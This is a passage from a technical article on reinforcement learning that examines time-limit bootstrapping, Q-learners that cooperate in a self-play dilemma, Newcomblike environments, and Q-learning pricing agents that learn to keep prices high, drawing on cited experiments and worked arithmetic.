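Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping. The target includes the reward the agent could have earned from its last state if the same run had continued past the cut-off.

"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" compares versions of Q-learning in a small grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20. Each move lost 1 point, staying still lost none, and the episode ended after three steps or on reaching a goal. A Q-learner that received the remaining time as an input went to the nearest goal if it could get there in time and otherwise stayed put. A Q-learner with partial-episode bootstrapping headed for the 50-point goal from every cell, even those more than three steps away.

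The second agent makes moves that lower its reward in the current episode and can't earn anything before the cut-off. It makes them because its value estimates come from other episodes that happened to start closer to the goal. No later episode benefits from these moves, since each episode starts from a randomly chosen cell. The behaviour is therefore myopic, even though it might seem to sacrifice reward for a later episode.

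A third Q-learner in the same grid used the mask at the time limit but couldn't see the remaining time. It always went for the nearest goal, even when it didn't have enough time to get there. The cell next to the 50-point goal was worth 49. One step further away, about a third of the updates came at the time limit and were masked, and the other two thirds bootstrapped from the 49. Pardo and colleagues' formula gives an average of −1 + ⅔ × 0.99 × 49, or about 31. That value then spread to cells from which the agent couldn't reach the goal in time.

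They point out that REINFORCE does not have this leak, because it uses complete observed returns. In this one respect, then, value-based methods are more prone to act for reward beyond a cut-off, even with a mask in place. REINFORCE still needs the remaining time as an input to do well on many such tasks.

The same choice of target also affects more complicated agents. In Hopper with a 300-step limit, a PPO agent that observed the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which gained some distance but left it falling. When Pardo and colleagues instead trained PPO with partial-episode bootstrapping on episodes of only 200 steps, the agent learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time.

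The final leap also shows why it matters which state the target bootstraps from. A robot that is falling at the cut-off is in a bad state, so bootstrapping from that last state lowers the leap's estimated value. Bootstrapping from the first state after the reset, when the robot is upright again, leaves out the effect of the fall and counts reward from the next episode. Pardo and colleagues note that in their method the agent never experiences a transition from the last state of one episode to the first state of the next.

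In the self-play dilemma, however, the last state of one episode is also the first state of the next, because nothing resets between steps. If a programmer treated each step as a run cut short by a time limit and followed the standard advice for time limits, they would produce exactly the unmasked target. The agent would then cooperate when γ exceeded ½.

Partial resets are an intermediate case. Suppose a reset returns a robot to its starting position but leaves a useful file on its disk. The estimated value of the last state may include what the file would be worth if the episode continued, and the next episode inherits the file. The agent could therefore end up preparing for later episodes even though no value estimate was bootstrapped across the reset.

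### Termination, truncation and mistakes in code

Gymnasium, a widely used software interface between learning programs and simulated environments, distinguishes the two kinds of ending. According to the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, termination means the agent reached a terminal state that is part of the task, such as by succeeding or falling over, while truncation means something outside the task, such as an external time limit, stopped the episode. The learning program should apply the mask at termination but bootstrap from the last state at truncation. A time limit that is part of the task counts as termination.

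Before version 0.26, environments in Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, returned a single "done" signal for both termination and truncation. Programs could look up the reason separately, but many didn't. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 handled the difference correctly (DQN is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table). It was the tutorial for TensorFlow Agents, a Google library that avoids the problem by returning a discount factor at each step instead of "done", much as in Huang's model.

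The tutorials applied the mask too often, which makes an agent more short-sighted than its designer intended. That mistake can't explain why an agent would sacrifice reward now for reward in a later episode.

The opposite mistake could happen in programs that run many copies of an environment at once and reset each copy automatically. Towers (2025), in *Deep Dive*, explains Gymnasium's options for these resets. In "same-step" mode, an environment resets during the step that ended its episode, so it returns the new episode's first observation and puts the old episode's last observation in a separate field. Reading the wrong field is harmless after a termination, because the mask removes the next state's value. After a truncation, a program that correctly decides to bootstrap but reads the wrong field will bootstrap from the next episode's first state. *The Value of Autoresetting* warns against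 this mistake.

In "next-step" mode, the reset takes a separate step, during which the environment ignores the agent's action. Towers's example code leaves that step out of the stored data. If a program stored it, the learner would treat it as an ordinary transition from the end of one episode to the start of the next. The value of the new episode's first state would then affect the estimated value of the old episode's final state, and any target that bootstrapped from that estimate.

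Neither source reports an agent that behaved differently because of such a bug, and in many cases the effect would be small. If all runs stop at the same time limit and the reset doesn't depend on what the agent did, the leak adds the same expected amount to every final target. The agent could learn to set up the next episode only if its actions also affected how that episode starts.

### Experiments that count reward after a reset

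Designers sometimes want an agent to count reward it receives after a reset. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, give the example of a robot learning to walk. If reward after the reset counts, the robot can learn when a fall is worthwhile instead of always avoiding falls.

The researchers trained agents on five simulated robots and six Atari games. They removed the time limits but kept the resets that followed a fall, a flip or the loss of all lives. The penalty was 10 points for each reset in the robot tasks and 1 point for each lost life in the games. For every task, they trained one set of agents to count reward after resets (the continuing version) and another to count it only up to the next reset (the episodic version). They then ran both kinds for 10,000 steps and recorded the reward per step and the number of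 resets.

On the robots they used PPO and three actor-critic methods, DDPG, TD3 and SAC, whose critics learn action values from stored experience, much as Q-learning does. The contrast was largest for Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot:

| Humanoid | Resets, continuing | Resets, episodic | Reward per step, continuing | Reward per step, episodic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 330.9 | 43.6 | 6.12 | 5.68 |
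| TD3 | 111.6 | 0.4 | 7.92 | 5.67 |
| SAC | 163.5 | 1.4 | 8.01 | 6.16 |
| PPO | 171.5 | 66.0 | 7.65 | 5.30 |

TD3's agents fell about once every 90 steps when they were trained to count reward from after a fall, and almost never when they weren't. A rough calculation suggests that falling this often sacrifices reward within the episode. If reward arrives evenly and γ = 0.99, one of the two values Wan and colleagues tried, earning 7.92 per step for 90 steps and then falling is worth about 470, while earning 5.67 per step without ever falling is worth 567. The agent that falls does better only if reward after the fall counts, which raises its total to about 790.

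The results for the other robots were less clear. Across all twenty pairings of robot and algorithm, the continuing version had a higher average reward per step in sixteen but more resets on average in only thirteen, and many of the differences were small enough to be noise. With HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that seldom flipped in either version, all four algorithms averaged fewer resets when later reward counted.

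The Atari experiments compared DQN with SAC and PPO. These are the average numbers of resets, with the continuing version first:

| Game | DQN | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 77.8 / 29.5 | 64.2 / 202.8 | 55.2 / 39.3 |
| Pong | 5.0 / 4.5 | 4.8 / 3.9 | 9.6 / 9.4 |
| Space Invaders | 24.2 / 12.8 | 44.5 / 9.6 | 38.9 / 35.8 |
| BeamRider | 16.2 / 4.9 | 9.2 / 3.2 | 19.4 / 19.6 |
| Seaquest | 24.8 / 10.6 | 39.2 / 4.6 | 18.2 / 18.6 |
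| Ms. Pac-Man | 54.1 / 32.2 | 39.4 / 31.9 | 51.1 / 33.4 |

Counting later reward led to more resets for DQN in all six games. PPO's resets rose clearly in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man and hardly changed in the other four. I think this is weak evidence that value-based methods respond more strongly to reward beyond a reset, because PPO's episodic agents already lost much more often than DQN's in several games (19.6 times against 4.9 in BeamRider), and the algorithms also differ in how they explore and reuse old data. On the robots, PPO's and SAC's resets each rose in four of five tasks, and DDPG's rose in fewer. PPO also has a bootstrapping critic, so none of these comparisons tests a policy gradient without one.

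Resets also became less frequent when Wan and colleagues raised the penalty for each one from 1 point to 100. In Humanoid, SAC's resets fell from 215.3 to 2.2 and PPO's from 201.7 to 111.8. SAC's reward per step, excluding the penalty, barely changed (7.64 against 7.61), so it could apparently get just as much reward without falling. This weakens the idea that SAC's agents fell in order to reach the next episode sooner. They may have had too little reason to learn to avoid falling when the penalty was small.

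Discounting also limits the effect. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004, so the next episode would barely affect even an unmasked learner's value estimates until the current one was nearly over. Raising γ would give distant rewards more weight, but in Humanoid, going from 0.99 to 0.999 cut the algorithms' advantage over a random policy by 42% to 75%.

None of these experiments tests whether an agent will deliberately give up reward before a reset to gain more after it. Wan and colleagues' resets returned the robots to the same range of starting positions whatever they had done, so the agents could change when the next episode started but not its starting conditions. The prediction that an unmasked learner will give up reward to improve its next episode therefore rests on the algebra of the self-play dilemma. A test would train a Q-table with four entries,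 a visible previous action and γ = 0.9, once with the mask and once without it. The estimate for cooperating should end up 0.5 below the estimate for defecting with the mask and 0.4 above it without the mask.

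## Q-learning with no weight on the future

Krueger and colleagues found that some Q-learners with γ = 0 cooperate on most steps of the self-play dilemma, whereas the REINFORCE agents defected. This is unexpected because Q-learning's target at γ = 0 is only the latest reward, which should lead the agent to defect.

These agents give no weight to future rewards. They can't observe their previous action, and their estimates mix rewards from periods when they mostly cooperated with rewards from periods when they mostly defected. This can make it hard to tell from the estimates that defecting always gives ½ more reward than cooperating.

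### Ten cooperators in thirty runs

The Q-learner has one estimate for each action, Q(C) and Q(D). Each is the average of every reward the agent has received for that action, so old rewards count as much as new ones. The agent is ε-greedy and takes a random action 10% of the time (ε = 0.1).

Krueger and colleagues ran this agent thirty times, for 3,000 steps each time. In ten runs it cooperated most of the time, and in the others it learned to defect. The main text shows only five of these runs, and in three of them the agent cooperated on about 80–90% of steps, so a reader who sees only those five will probably overestimate how common the effect is. With only thirty runs, a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 51% would fit these results. Cooperation also persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, although they acknowledge that they haven't proved it would last forever.

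The agents also needed help to start cooperating. Krueger and colleagues report in the appendix that they fixed the state before the first step to "cooperated", which would normally happen only half the time. They also gave each agent one made-up memory of defecting after a defection and receiving −½. Without this kind of start, the agents always learned to defect.

### How the agent returns to cooperation

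A short example shows how the estimates can keep bringing the agent back to cooperation. Suppose Q(C) starts at zero, while the made-up memory sets Q(D) to −½. The agent cooperates 19 times before it first defects at random:

| Step | Action | Reward | Q(C) afterwards | Q(D) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | Cooperates | 0 each time | 0 | −0.5 |
| 20 | Defects at random | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| 21 | Cooperates (tie) | −1 | −0.05 | 0 |
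| 22 | Defects | ½ | −0.05 | 0.17 |
| 23 | Defects | −½ | −0.05 | 0 |
| 24 | Defects | −½ | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| 25 | Cooperates | −1 | −0.095 | −0.10 |
| 26 | Cooperates | 0 | −0.091 | −0.10 |

While the agent is cooperating, a random defection usually gives a reward of ½ and raises Q(D). These defections are rare, so Q(D) rises slowly. Once Q(D) overtakes Q(C), the agent defects on almost every step. Each defection that follows another gives a reward of −½, and because these are so frequent, Q(D) falls quickly. The agent then returns to cooperating, which gives a reward of −1 on the first step and 0 on later steps.

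The 19 early cooperations keep Q(C) from falling far when the agent gets −1. Suppose instead that the first random defection comes after only two cooperations. The next cooperation then lowers Q(C) to −⅓, and the agent defects another ten or eleven times before Q(D) falls that far. When it cooperates again, it gets −1 and Q(C) drops to −½. The agent then keeps defecting, because Q(D) includes some defections that followed a cooperation and got ½, so it always stays above −½. A random cooperation usually comes after a defection and gets −1, which lowers Q(C) further.

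This is probably why the starting conditions matter so much. If the state before the first step is "defected", the agent's first cooperation earns −1, so Q(C) starts at −1. Without the made-up memory, the estimates start equal, so nothing leads the agent to cooperate many times in a row before it tries defecting. Sensitivity to early luck could also explain why two thirds of the agents defected even with the special start.

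### Working backwards from the estimates

In the ten cooperative runs, both estimates stayed around −0.07. We can infer the agents' behavior from this value.

Let f_C be the share of cooperations that came immediately after another cooperation, and f_D the share of defections that came immediately after a cooperation. Cooperating pays 0 after a cooperation and −1 after a defection, while defecting pays ½ or −½. The averages are therefore

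Q(C) = f_C − 1

Q(D) = f_D − ½

If both equal −0.07, then f_C is 0.93 and f_D is 0.43. That is, 93% of cooperations followed a cooperation, but only 43% of defections did. This difference is the policy-state correlation, a link between what the agent does now and the situation its earlier actions created. Subtracting one estimate from the other shows how it affects the agent's choice:

Q(C) − Q(D) = f_C − f_D − ½

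If the agent's probability of cooperating never changed, its present action would be independent of its previous one. Then f_C and f_D would be equal, and defecting would lead by ½, as it does in the REINFORCE update. In the cooperative runs, f_C and f_D differ by 50 percentage points, which exactly cancels that lead.

Since 7% of cooperations came after a defection, runs of cooperation lasted about 1 / 0.07 ≈ 14 steps on average. Runs of defection lasted about 1 / 0.43 ≈ 2.3 steps. The agent therefore cooperated about 86% of the time, which fits the 80–90% that Krueger and colleagues observed.

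Random actions alone don't explain why these agents cooperated only 86% of the time. An agent that always preferred to cooperate would cooperate on 95% of steps, because half of its random actions would be cooperations. To cooperate only 86% of the time, an agent must have preferred defecting on about 10% of steps, and those steps account for roughly two thirds of its defections.

If the preferred action stayed the same for a long time, the average rewards would be:

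| Preferred action | Average reward for cooperating | Average reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Defect | −0.95 | −0.45 |

Defecting is ½ better in both rows. But nearly all of the agent's cooperations come from the first row, while most of its defections come from times when it preferred to defect, so pooling the rows can make the actions look equally good. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when a difference within groups disappears or reverses after pooling. The second row is also close to the estimates Krueger and colleagues report for runs that ended in defection, about −0.92 for cooperating and −0.45 for defecting.

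By the same arithmetic, the agent can cooperate at most 90% of the time in the long run. If it cooperates a share p of the time over a long history, its average reward is (p − 1)/2. When both estimates equal Q, this average must also equal Q, so p = 1 + 2Q. Random defections follow at least 5% of cooperations, so about 5% or more of cooperations must follow a defection. This keeps Q(C) at −0.05 or below, and therefore p at 0.9 or below. More generally, the limit is 1 − ε, so more exploration would lower it, even if it helped some agents discover cooperation.

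REINFORCE avoids this problem because it uses each reward once, to adjust the policy that just produced the action, and keeps no average of what defecting earned under older policies. Letting the Q-learner see its previous action would also fix the problem, because it would keep separate estimates for when it had just cooperated and when it had just defected. When Krueger and colleagues weakened the correlation by context swapping, no agent cooperated more than half the time.

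### Policies that value-based learning can settle on

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied which policies value-based agents can converge to when rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as on the action it takes.

An example from the literature is a self-driving car that learns to drive carefully. If the car varies its style at random and other drivers don't know which style it is using that day, careful driving may look clearly better. But once many such cars are on the road and people know they are careful, other drivers may start to cut them off. The effect of driving carefully on a given day then depends on whether the car is known to drive carefully in general.

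The name "Newcomblike" comes from Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which someone chooses between taking one closed box and taking that box plus a second box with a visible prize. A predictor has already put a large prize in the closed box if it expected the person to leave the second box behind. In one version that Bell and colleagues use, the predictor's guess has the same probabilities as the agent's own policy, and the rewards are:

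| | Predicted to take one | Predicted to take both |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 10 | 0 |
| Takes both boxes | 15 | 5 |

This is the self-play dilemma with different numbers. Adding 1 to every reward in the dilemma and then multiplying by 10 gives these payoffs, with "takes one box" in place of "cooperates" and the prediction in place of the previous action. The previous action comes from the policy one step earlier, whereas the predictor responds to the current policy, but this makes no difference once the policy stops changing.

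Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based agent can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning a policy whose every action has the highest expected reward given that the agent is following that policy. If the agent settled on a policy that took a worse action, its estimates would eventually show that the action was worse, and it would move away from that policy. The result assumes that the agent acts on its best estimates in the limit and that those estimates become accurate if the policy settles. Q-learning meets the accuracy condition in many such environments if it keeps exploring and uses suitable learning rates.

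In the self-play dilemma, defecting is ½ better than cooperating under every policy, so always defecting is the only ratifiable policy, even though an agent that always cooperates would earn more than one that always defects. An agent that keeps exploring and still cooperates most of the time therefore can't have converged.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover the experiment, because the agents kept taking 10% of their actions at random instead of always choosing the action they estimated to be best. But the same reasoning applies. If an agent settled on preferring cooperation, its average rewards would approach −0.05 for cooperating and 0.45 for defecting, so it would start to prefer defecting.

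Unless the agent keeps exploring, Bell and colleagues can show only that the actions a policy actually takes must be equally good, and a policy that always takes the same action meets this condition automatically. An agent with the special starting conditions and ε = 0 would cooperate forever, because it would keep getting 0 and its only experience of defecting would be a loss of ½. It would converge only because it never tried defecting again.

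The results are less clear if exploration fades gradually. Bell and colleagues prove that any actions an agent keeps taking with a positive long-run frequency must be equally good when the agent takes each of them all the time. Always cooperating earns 0 and always defecting earns −½, so the agent can't settle into a fixed mixture of the two. Another of their results allows an agent whose share of cooperation approaches 100%, although it keeps returning to defection and its policy never converges. That agrees with the 1 − ε ceiling, which approaches 100% as ε approaches zero. However, the theorem gives only a necessary condition, so it doesn't show that such an agent exists.

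Some environments force an agent to keep changing its policy. In Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between two cities, and Death predicts the traveller's policy and goes to the city where he expects the traveller to be. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An ε-greedy agent always favours one action, so it can never converge to that policy. In the self-play dilemma, by contrast, the agent can easily converge to the ratifiable policy, which is to defect, and twenty of the thirty agents did so. The other ten kept cycling because of how they started.

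Bell and colleagues also ran an ε-greedy agent that used historical averages, as in the self-play experiment, in a version of rock-paper-scissors. Its opponent chose each move with the same probability as the agent did, and the penalty for a loss was ten times the reward for a win. In five runs with ε = 0.01, the agent kept switching between moves, and the cycles grew longer. The researchers believe its action frequencies never converge either, but couldn't prove it. So cycling doesn't depend on the particular rewards of the self-play dilemma, although when it occurs with other rewards, it usually has nothing to do with sacrificing reward for a later episode.

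Their theorems cover only value-based learners, and they leave policy gradients for future work, so the theorems don't show that policy gradients behave better in general. The evidence for a difference in the self-play dilemma comes from the derivation of the REINFORCE update and the experiments with it.

### The comparison with evidential decision theory

Philosophers use Newcomb's problem to compare two theories of rational choice. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects, which is taking both boxes, because the contents of the closed box are already fixed. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news, so it recommends taking only the closed box, which is good news about what the predictor put inside.

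The cooperative Q-learner can naturally be called evidential, because its estimate for cooperating is the average reward on steps when it cooperated, whether or not cooperating caused that reward. Krueger and colleagues informally describe the same kind of reasoning, in which an agent that is cooperating infers that it probably cooperated on the last step too and should expect a higher reward.

This description fits the estimates. In the cooperative runs, the agent's cooperation was evidence that it had cooperated before, since 93% of cooperations followed a cooperation, compared with 43% of defections.

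However, the comparison is a misleading explanation of why the agent cooperates. The evidence from cooperating raised the expected reward by exactly as much as the act itself lowered it, so the agent's estimates for the two actions were tied. An agent persuaded by evidential reasoning would have a lasting preference for cooperation, whereas the Q-learner keeps switching back to defection and never cooperates after an unlucky start.

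The correlation also exists only because the policy changes. Suppose an evidential reasoner knew that it had been following the same policy for a while, and that this policy cooperated 95% of the time. Whatever it did next, the chance that it had cooperated on the previous step would be 95%. Its next action would give it no evidence about the previous one, so it would defect. The Q-learner can't account for this because its estimates don't record which policy produced each reward.

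Whether a learner favours the evidential choice depends a lot on what it assigns values to. Bell and colleagues point out that learners in earlier work usually assigned values directly to policies. Such learners tend to settle on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility, which in the self-play dilemma would be to always cooperate. Q-learning chooses a policy but assigns values to individual actions.

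*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that computes the expected reward of many whole policies and picks the best. In a version of Newcomb's problem with prizes of 10 and 1, the agent took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent would learn to do this from rewards.

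The result also depends on how the predictor works. In the most common version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor guesses the actual action with a fixed accuracy, even if the agent randomizes. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary decision process. Taking one box is then correlated with a more favorable prediction even if the policy never changes, so ordinary Q-learning can learn to take one box. This may be relevant to *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), which reports that simple learners chose the action with the highest expected utility in both Newcomb's problem and a prisoner's dilemma. One of these learners was SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, but it used γ = 0.9, so this wasn't a test of an agent that puts no weight on the future.

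### Longer memories and larger agents

The cycle depends on the agent's estimates including rewards from its earlier policies. Suppose we replaced the averages with a learning rate of α = 1, so that each estimate was the last reward for that action. After a random defection gave a reward of ½, the agent would defect again and get −½. It would then return to cooperating and get −1. Defecting would now have the higher estimate, so the agent would keep defecting unless it cooperated at random twice in a row, which has a chance of only 1 in 400 on any given pair of steps. Even then, it would cooperate for only about 20 steps on average before another random defection restarted the sequence.

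Larger value-based agents often train on stored steps. DQN, for instance, repeatedly trains on random samples from a replay buffer of past steps. If the buffer contains steps from several policies and the agent can't see what its earlier actions changed, its estimates could suffer from the same pooling. Discarding old steps would weaken the effect, and showing the agent the relevant history could remove it. This is only a prediction from the small case, and a neural network that estimates values for many situations at once might behave quite differently.

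The same concern applies to actor-critic methods that learn from stored experience, such as SAC. If the critic has pooled rewards from different policies, it could push the actor in the wrong direction. A value-based learner that used only recent data from a nearly constant policy would be much less affected.

Evan Hubinger has released code for replicating parts of the self-play experiments, but the evidence for cooperation in Q-learning seems to come mainly from the original runs. Runs with other starting memories and other values of ε would help show how often agents cooperate. Competing sellers that set prices by Q-learning can go through a similar cycle without specially chosen starting memories, so the need for them may be partly specific to this game.

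The forum post *non myopia stories* argues for expecting myopic (short-sighted) agents by default, partly because its author knows of no demonstration of non-myopic behaviour without meta-learning (a second layer of training that adjusts the learning itself). A commenter replied with the Q-learning result. The reply is correct about behaviour, since the cooperative agents repeatedly gave up ½ on one step and gained 1 on the next. They averaged about −0.07 per step, compared with about −0.47 for agents that settled on defecting. But the later gain never entered the estimate for the action that produced it. If cooperating stopped affecting the next step and each agent received the same inherited rewards from a recording, the estimates would favour cooperation just as much, at least until the agent's actions diverged from the recorded ones.

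## Pricing algorithms and repeated games

Economists have spent years training reinforcement learners to set prices against one another because they worry that pricing software could learn to keep prices high without anyone telling it to. Their work is probably the largest body of experiments with value-based and policy-gradient learners on the same task. Typically, two simulated sellers set prices simultaneously, customers divide between them, and each seller's reward is its profit for the round. The sellers repeat this thousands or millions of times.

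A pricing round is much like a one-step episode whose outcome affects the next one. A seller earns more in the current round by undercutting its rival, but both earn less if they keep undercutting each other. If the seller keeps its price high instead, it gives up some profit now but may gain later if its rival's price stays high as a result.

The evidence is indirect, though. Most experimenters set γ close to 1 and put no mask between rounds, so they intend the sellers to look ahead. The sellers also learn at the same time, so high prices can come from errors that each seller's changing behaviour causes in the other's estimates. A seller's estimates can credit a price with the later profit it led to only if the seller observes past prices and γ is above zero. Otherwise, high prices need another explanation.

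### Sellers that see past prices

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment. Two sellers, each a Q-learner with γ = 0.95, choose among 15 prices after seeing both sellers' prices from the previous round, so each Q-table has 225 states and 3,375 entries. The sellers choose prices completely at random at first, then explore less and less. A session ends once neither seller's preferred price in any state has changed for 100,000 rounds.

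The competitive price in this market is about 1.47. It is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, meaning that neither seller could earn more by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93. Calvano and colleagues measure where profits end up between these two points:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ is 0 for competitive sellers and 1 for a perfect cartel. It averaged 0.85 in the main set of 1,000 sessions and was between 0.70 and 0.90 across a wide range of learning rates and exploration speeds.

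Under the demand formula, each seller earns about 0.337 per round if both charge the monopoly price and 0.223 if both charge the competitive price. A seller that cuts its price to about 1.66 while its rival stays at the monopoly price earns about 0.412 that round, so keeping the monopoly price forgoes roughly 0.075 in that round. If the rival would respond to a cut by charging the competitive price forever, keeping the monopoly price is worthwhile when γ exceeds 0.075 / (0.412 − 0.223), or about 0.4.

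The simulations roughly fit this. As Calvano and colleagues lowered γ, Δ fell to 0.16 at γ = 0.35, and the coarse price grid alone could produce about 0.12. Sellers with no memory of past prices also earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. However, Δ rose a little as γ approached zero, which doesn't fit. Calvano and colleagues think this is because a lower γ also gives new rewards more weight in each update, which can disrupt learning.

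Calvano and colleagues then forced one trained seller to undercut the other for a single round and let both follow their learned strategies afterwards. When both had been charging 1.78, the other seller dropped its price by about 13% in the next round, and prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. The cut reduced the first seller's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. They conclude that the sellers had learned to punish price cuts.

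### Is it really punishment?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same market and found the same pattern. Prices settled about two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and a one-round price cut wasn't profitable in 92% of pairs.

However, in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, forcing a seller to *raise* its price also made the rival cut its own. In 914 pairs, all 225 states eventually led back to the same prices or the same cycle of prices, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that a real punishment strategy can respond to any departure from the agreed price, so these results don't rule one out, but they mean that a price drop followed by a recovery isn't good evidence of one.

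Their more damaging result is that a seller planning perfectly against its partner's learned strategy, held fixed, could earn 17.5% more on average. Both sellers were already doing the best they could in only one pair. In five pairs trained more like the original ones, the average gain was still 10.4%. Calvano and colleagues had reported an average loss of only 0.2%, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read that figure as covering a change to one step followed by a return to the old strategy. The larger gains come from plans that keep departing from it.

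A Q-learner with γ = 0.95 can miss a lot of profit because it compares a well-tested price with poorly tested alternatives. Its estimate for the price it usually charges includes profit from later rounds, as planning requires. But because exploration fades, its estimates for other prices rest on a few old samples, many from a time when the rival behaved differently. The drop in Δ at low γ still suggests that later profit matters to the result, but some of what looks like patience probably occurs because the sellers haven't learned that better options exist.

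Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired trained sellers with partners they had not trained with, without further learning, and the price measure fell from 0.67 to 0.13. This is weaker evidence against planning, because a seller that had planned well for one partner's behavior could also do badly against a different partner.

### From defection to cooperation in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

With 3,375 entries per seller, it is hard to follow how the estimates come to favour high prices. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a game small enough to follow. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, and each sees both actions from the previous round. Both act from the same Q-table. The following payoffs satisfy their conditions:

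| | Other defects | Other cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Defects | 1 | 4 |
| Cooperates | 0 | 3 |

The cooperative strategy in their proof is Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift. It cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and defects otherwise. Suppose two Pavlov players have been cooperating and one defects once. It gets 4 instead of 3. In the next round both defect and get 1 instead of 3, and after that both cooperate again. Defecting gains 1 now and loses 2 a round later, so cooperating is better when γ is above ½.

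This is ordinary planning across rounds by way of bootstrapped estimates, and a terminal mask after every round would prevent it.

Always defecting is stable too, so which strategy do Q-learners reach? Bertrand and colleagues prove that players who start out always defecting can end up at Pavlov, even without exploration, if the table starts with suitable values. Here is an example with γ = 0.6 and a small learning rate, starting after a round in which both defected:

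| Estimate | Start | Lose-shift begins | Pavlov begins | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect after both defected | 4.5 | just under 4 | just under 4 | just under 4 |
| Cooperate after both defected | 4 | 4 | about 5 | about 5 |
| Defect after both cooperated | 6 | 6 | just under 5 | just under 5 |
| Cooperate after both cooperated | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |

At first the players keep defecting and getting 1, so the estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5. When it drops below 4, they start to cooperate after mutual defection. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between cooperating and defecting. Bertrand and colleagues call this policy lose-shift.

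While the players alternate, the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards 4.375. Once it drops below 5, they also cooperate after mutual cooperation, which completes the Pavlov policy. From then on they get 3 every round, and the estimate for continuing to cooperate rises to 3 / (1 − 0.6) = 7.5.

The starting values have to be optimistic because they make the players explore. The players stop defecting only because it turns out worse than their untested estimate for cooperating. With these payoffs, the estimate for cooperating must start between 2.5 and 4.375 after mutual defection, and between 4.375 and 7.5 after mutual cooperation. In the runs where Bertrand and colleagues broke one of their conditions, the players didn't reach Pavlov.

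Under a second theorem, players that explore reach Pavlov or lose-shift with high probability if exploration and the learning rate are small enough. The result fails with too much exploration. In simulations, cooperation disappeared when players took the lower-ranked action 20% of the time.

Bertrand and colleagues found similar behaviour in DQN, the neural-network version of Q-learning. Since they couldn't set its estimates directly, they first trained it for 500 iterations against a random player, which taught it to defect. It then played against itself while exploration fell from 50% to 1%, and it reached Pavlov after around 6,000 iterations. It took a different path, however, cooperating for a while even after rounds in which only one player had cooperated.

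The proof relies heavily on the shared table. Without exploration, two players who use the same table and start from mutual defection always make the same move, so they learn only from mutual cooperation and mutual defection and never receive the 4 points for defecting against a cooperator. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which players with separate tables switch between strategies but mostly play Pavlov. The proof shows that Q-learning can find a far-sighted strategy, but it doesn't compare value-based and policy-gradient methods, because the paper leaves policy gradients to future work.

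### Linked errors in learners without memory

Now suppose the players have separate tables and can't see the past. Each table has only two entries, and γ = 0. Let f_C be the share of a player's cooperations that met a cooperating rival, and f_D the same share for its defections. With the payoffs above, the average rewards differ by

Q(C) − Q(D) = 3(f_C − f_D) − 1

If the rival's behaviour is unrelated to the player's own, the two shares, f_C and f_D, are equal and defecting looks better by 1. But if both players tend to cooperate in the same periods and defect in the same periods, f_C is higher than f_D, and a difference of one third is enough to make the two actions look equally good. This is the same policy-state correlation as in the single-agent cycle, except that the changing situation now comes from another learner.

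Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, use the term spontaneous coupling for the tendency of two independent Q-learners' estimates to rise and fall together, although neither learner monitors the other. Suppose both are cooperating and one discovers that defecting earns 4. It starts to defect, so the other's cooperation earns nothing, and soon both defect. Their estimates for defecting then fall together as both earn 1. If their Q-tables are similar enough, they also return to cooperation at about the same time.

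According to Bertrand and colleagues, the model used by Banchio and Mantegazza has no equilibrium in which memoryless learners strictly prefer cooperation. Always defecting is an equilibrium. For some payoffs and exploration rates, there is another in which the learners estimate equal values for cooperating and defecting, and cooperate part of the time.

Changing which actions get updated can break the link. An ordinary Q-learner updates only the action it took, while a *synchronous* learner updates every action after every round, using the reward each would have earned against what the rival actually did. Both entries then average over the same rival actions, so f_C equals f_D and defecting keeps its lead of 1. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes showed that synchronous updating drives prices down to the competitive level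 when sellers are short-sighted. Ordinary learners in that setting therefore reach high prices because they don't evaluate the actions they didn't take.

The size of the effect varies widely between experiments. Calvano and colleagues found only small gains for memoryless sellers, but they describe an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak in which short-sighted, memoryless Q-learners restricted output even more than far-sighted ones that remembered past actions.

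### Changing partners

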